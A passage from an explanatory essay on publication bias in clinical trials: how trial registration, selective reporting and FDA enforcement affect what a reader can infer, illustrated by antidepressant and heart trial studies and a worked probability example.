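Of the 15 newer trials that were not positive, six never appeared in a journal. Turner and colleagues' list gives no registry number for any of them. All 22 trials with a number were published in a journal in some form. This fits the idea that registration makes it harder to leave a trial unpublished, but five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could explain most of the pattern.

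Two other trials, of desvenlafaxine, were registered, but the paper reporting them was still misleading. Neither trial had found a significant benefit. The company pooled them in one paper and changed how it handled patients who dropped out, and the combined result was significant. Pooling alone would not have made it so. The paper did report each trial's nonsignificant result, but not until the fifth page of the results section.

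Turner and colleagues think the new registration rules played a major part in the improvement, but they say lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

A sharper change appeared in heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

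Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers could have chosen the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the 25 might have looked successful, which is not far from the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin went through several rival explanations:

- Later trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments, which are harder to beat than placebos. But 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier trials.
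- Drug companies might have had less influence. In fact, 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support.
- Researchers might have run out of promising drugs. Kaplan and Irvin doubt this, because regulators had already approved the treatments in these trials.
- Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. They accept that this could explain part of the change.
- The NHLBI took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones themselves. This too could have made a difference.

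Their list of trials suggests another explanation for the drop. Ten of the 17 early successes were based on a measurement such as blood pressure or the condition of an artery, which a drug can change without preventing heart attacks. Most later trials counted heart attacks, strokes, deaths and similar events. This difference cannot explain the whole drop, though. On a rough count, 7 of the 14 early trials that counted such events found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

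Registration began for all these trials at once, so Kaplan and Irvin could not separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000, and they say they have not shown that it caused the decline. The antidepressant studies are better evidence that companies withheld results, because they compare two accounts of the same trials. The heart study suggests how much difference it makes when researchers must choose their main outcome in advance.

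### Blanks in the register

Registering a trial does not guarantee that its results will be made public. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009), in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, found that most registered trials of cancer drugs remained unpublished. US law now requires many sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completing a trial. According to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*, an internal FDA analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials that this rule probably covers.

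The FDA (2026) says that on 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It can seek fines of up to $10,000 a day, but as of April it had never collected one for missing results. Turner and colleagues say uncollected fines could have exceeded $5 billion by 2022. Formal notices seem to work on the few companies that get them. TechTarget describes two, Acceleron in 2021 and Ocugen in 2022, that posted their results after the FDA threatened action. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA also sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026.

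Lax enforcement weakens the register even for a sophisticated learner, because a missing result is less suspicious when missing results are common. Suppose three in ten trials go unreported through carelessness, whatever they found, and the drug company also hides all its failures. Each trial of a working drug then has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of appearing as a favourable result and a 51% chance of being blank. For a useless drug, the figures are 28% and 72%. If the register lists ten trials, and the learner sees four favourable results and six blanks, the likelihood ratio is

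(0.49/0.28)⁴ × (0.51/0.72)⁶ ≈ 1.18,

and the probability that the drug works is about 54%. Without the carelessness, it would be 13%. Chasing up forgetful researchers therefore also makes it easier to spot companies that hide failures on purpose.

### Deciding what the complete record should contain

Before anyone can check that nothing relevant was left out, someone has to define what is relevant. This is fairly easy for clinical trials, which have a start date, a list of patients and a stated aim, although the US reporting rule exempts the earliest trials in humans. It is much harder for a politician's career. Noels and colleagues, who audited chatbots for omissions, had to judge relevance by what most of the chatbots mentioned.

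A register cannot contain evidence that nobody gathered. Suppose a company runs ten trials of its drug against a placebo and none against a cheaper drug that may work just as well. Even with the complete record, a doctor can't tell which drug is better. The doctor can see that the company never compared them, but only by thinking to look for the comparison.

The learner also has to trust whoever keeps the register. If the registrar leaves out six of a company's ten trials, the learner cannot tell that company from one that ran only four. Publishing a root for the register every day would expose any later deletion, but not a trial that was never entered. Only someone with independent knowledge, such as a patient who took part in the missing trial, could report that omission.

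Even a complete record may be too long to read. Most doctors will read a summary, and whoever writes it becomes a new sender who decides what to include. The desvenlafaxine paper misled readers in this way, although it reported the results of both trials. A rival with access to the same record could point out what the summary omits, as the opposing debater did with the captain's story.

A learner can also test the summary by reading part of the record, if the learner chooses which part. Suppose a record contains 1,000 results, 50 of them unfavourable, and the summary mentions none of those 50. A learner who reads 60 results picked at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the summary instead omits a single result that would have settled the question, the learner has only a 6% chance of finding it.
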